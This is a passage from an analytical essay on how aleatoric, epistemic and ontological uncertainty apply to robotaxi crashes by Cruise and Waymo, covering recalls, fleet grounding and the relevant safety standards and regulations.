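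The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed a recall the following month. According to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, it covered 950 vehicles and a defect that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. (Much of what outsiders know comes from the investigation that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash, notes that the published technical report is redacted.)

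No single kind of uncertainty fits the whole crash. The first impact was aleatoric for the robotaxi, because no measurement available to it could have shown in time that the other driver would knock a pedestrian into its lane. More data about pedestrians would not have helped. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian because it misclassified the collision and its design did not deal properly with a person under the car.

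Pulling over was a tolerance measure meant to make the car safe after a collision, but it introduced a new danger. A safer rule would be to stay still after any collision unless the car can confirm that nobody is underneath. This rule doesn't require a complete list of collision types.

CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a similar first impact in Dallas in August 2026, when a car struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. After the San Francisco collision, no developer could call such an event unimaginable, but a car still cannot predict when one will happen.

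### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who was running across the street to her primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child came from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, she had got out of the last of five queuing cars and crossed quickly between it and the car in front (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026).

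Waymo says that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the human and the Waymo car both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds after the car did. The comparison assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph, but a careful driver might already have slowed down because there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

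A slightly slower car would have stopped before reaching the child. Over a given distance, equally hard braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Here the speed fell from 17 to 6 mph, so its square fell by 253, which is enough to stop a car travelling at just under 16 mph. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

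A pedestrian hidden by a queue of cars outside a school is a foreseeable danger, but as with any hidden pedestrian, engineers can disagree about whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Either way, the safety measure is to drive more slowly beside the queue.

### Naming the kind before the crash

People could have imagined each of these events before the crash, because they know that pedestrians cross between junctions, that a driver should not move off with someone under the car, and that children run out near schools. Hindsight mainly showed which of the many possible omissions would matter.

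The ontological label is especially hard to check because it depends on what the developers failed to think of, which crash reports rarely record.

Before release, a team could ask what would protect a pedestrian if its diagnosis of the uncertainty were wrong. In the Tempe crash, the answer would have included braking hard for any moving object, whatever its class. In the San Francisco crash, the answer would have been for the car to stay still after the collision.

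### Repairing cars already on the road

Gansch and Adee's preferred answer to ontological uncertainty is field observation, which does lead to repairs but does not guarantee that they will work. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a Waymo recall after several of the company's cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles and updated their software because they had illegally passed stopped school buses. Blad reports that the violations in Austin continued, and that the school district had documented 23 by January. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was fully in place. The update therefore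 did not solve the problem, though it may have had some effect, since the period after it was long and more cars may have been driving.

One incident shows why the diagnosis matters. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to Land Line. The car had stopped and requested help, as a tolerance measure should make it do, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. More training images of school buses might make such queries rarer, but they would not correct the assistant's mistake.

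When a repair may take a long time, the manufacturer can take the cars off the road. *What's Really Different with AI?* recommends that a company's safety processes should be able to ground the fleet in severe cases until the company has dealt with the problem. Like lowering the speed, grounding the fleet protects people before anyone has worked out the cause.

### What standards and regulators require

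ISO 21448 requires developers to look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, change the system or restrict its use where necessary, and monitor it after release. Its area of unknown hazardous scenarios overlaps with ontological uncertainty but is broader, because it can include new combinations of familiar things.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, has developers refine an AI system's safety requirements to manage uncertainty, and it covers measures during both development and operation. For example, a general requirement to detect pedestrians might lead to specific requirements for the training data and for a run-time monitor.

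UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the assurance argument. Developers have to define measurements that would show if a claim in the argument is no longer true, then use results from the road to correct the argument or the vehicle. This is close to what Gansch and Adee want from field observation.

Regulators also focus on what happens after release. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and manage gaps they discover later. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a system for managing software updates. In the United States, NHTSA relies largely on mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls, as in the Cruise and Waymo cases. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark and provides for monitoring vehicles in use.

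The overall structure of these standards and rules follows the tasks involved (finding hazards, refining requirements, testing, monitoring and updating), not the distinction between aleatoric, epistemic and ontological uncertainty. A manufacturer can use the three kinds of uncertainty to organise these tasks, but it still has to show that its measures are effective. Checking whether a definition or annex in the two ISO documents uses the three terms, or exactly what ISO/PAS 8800 means by managing uncertainty, requires the full texts, which ISO sells.
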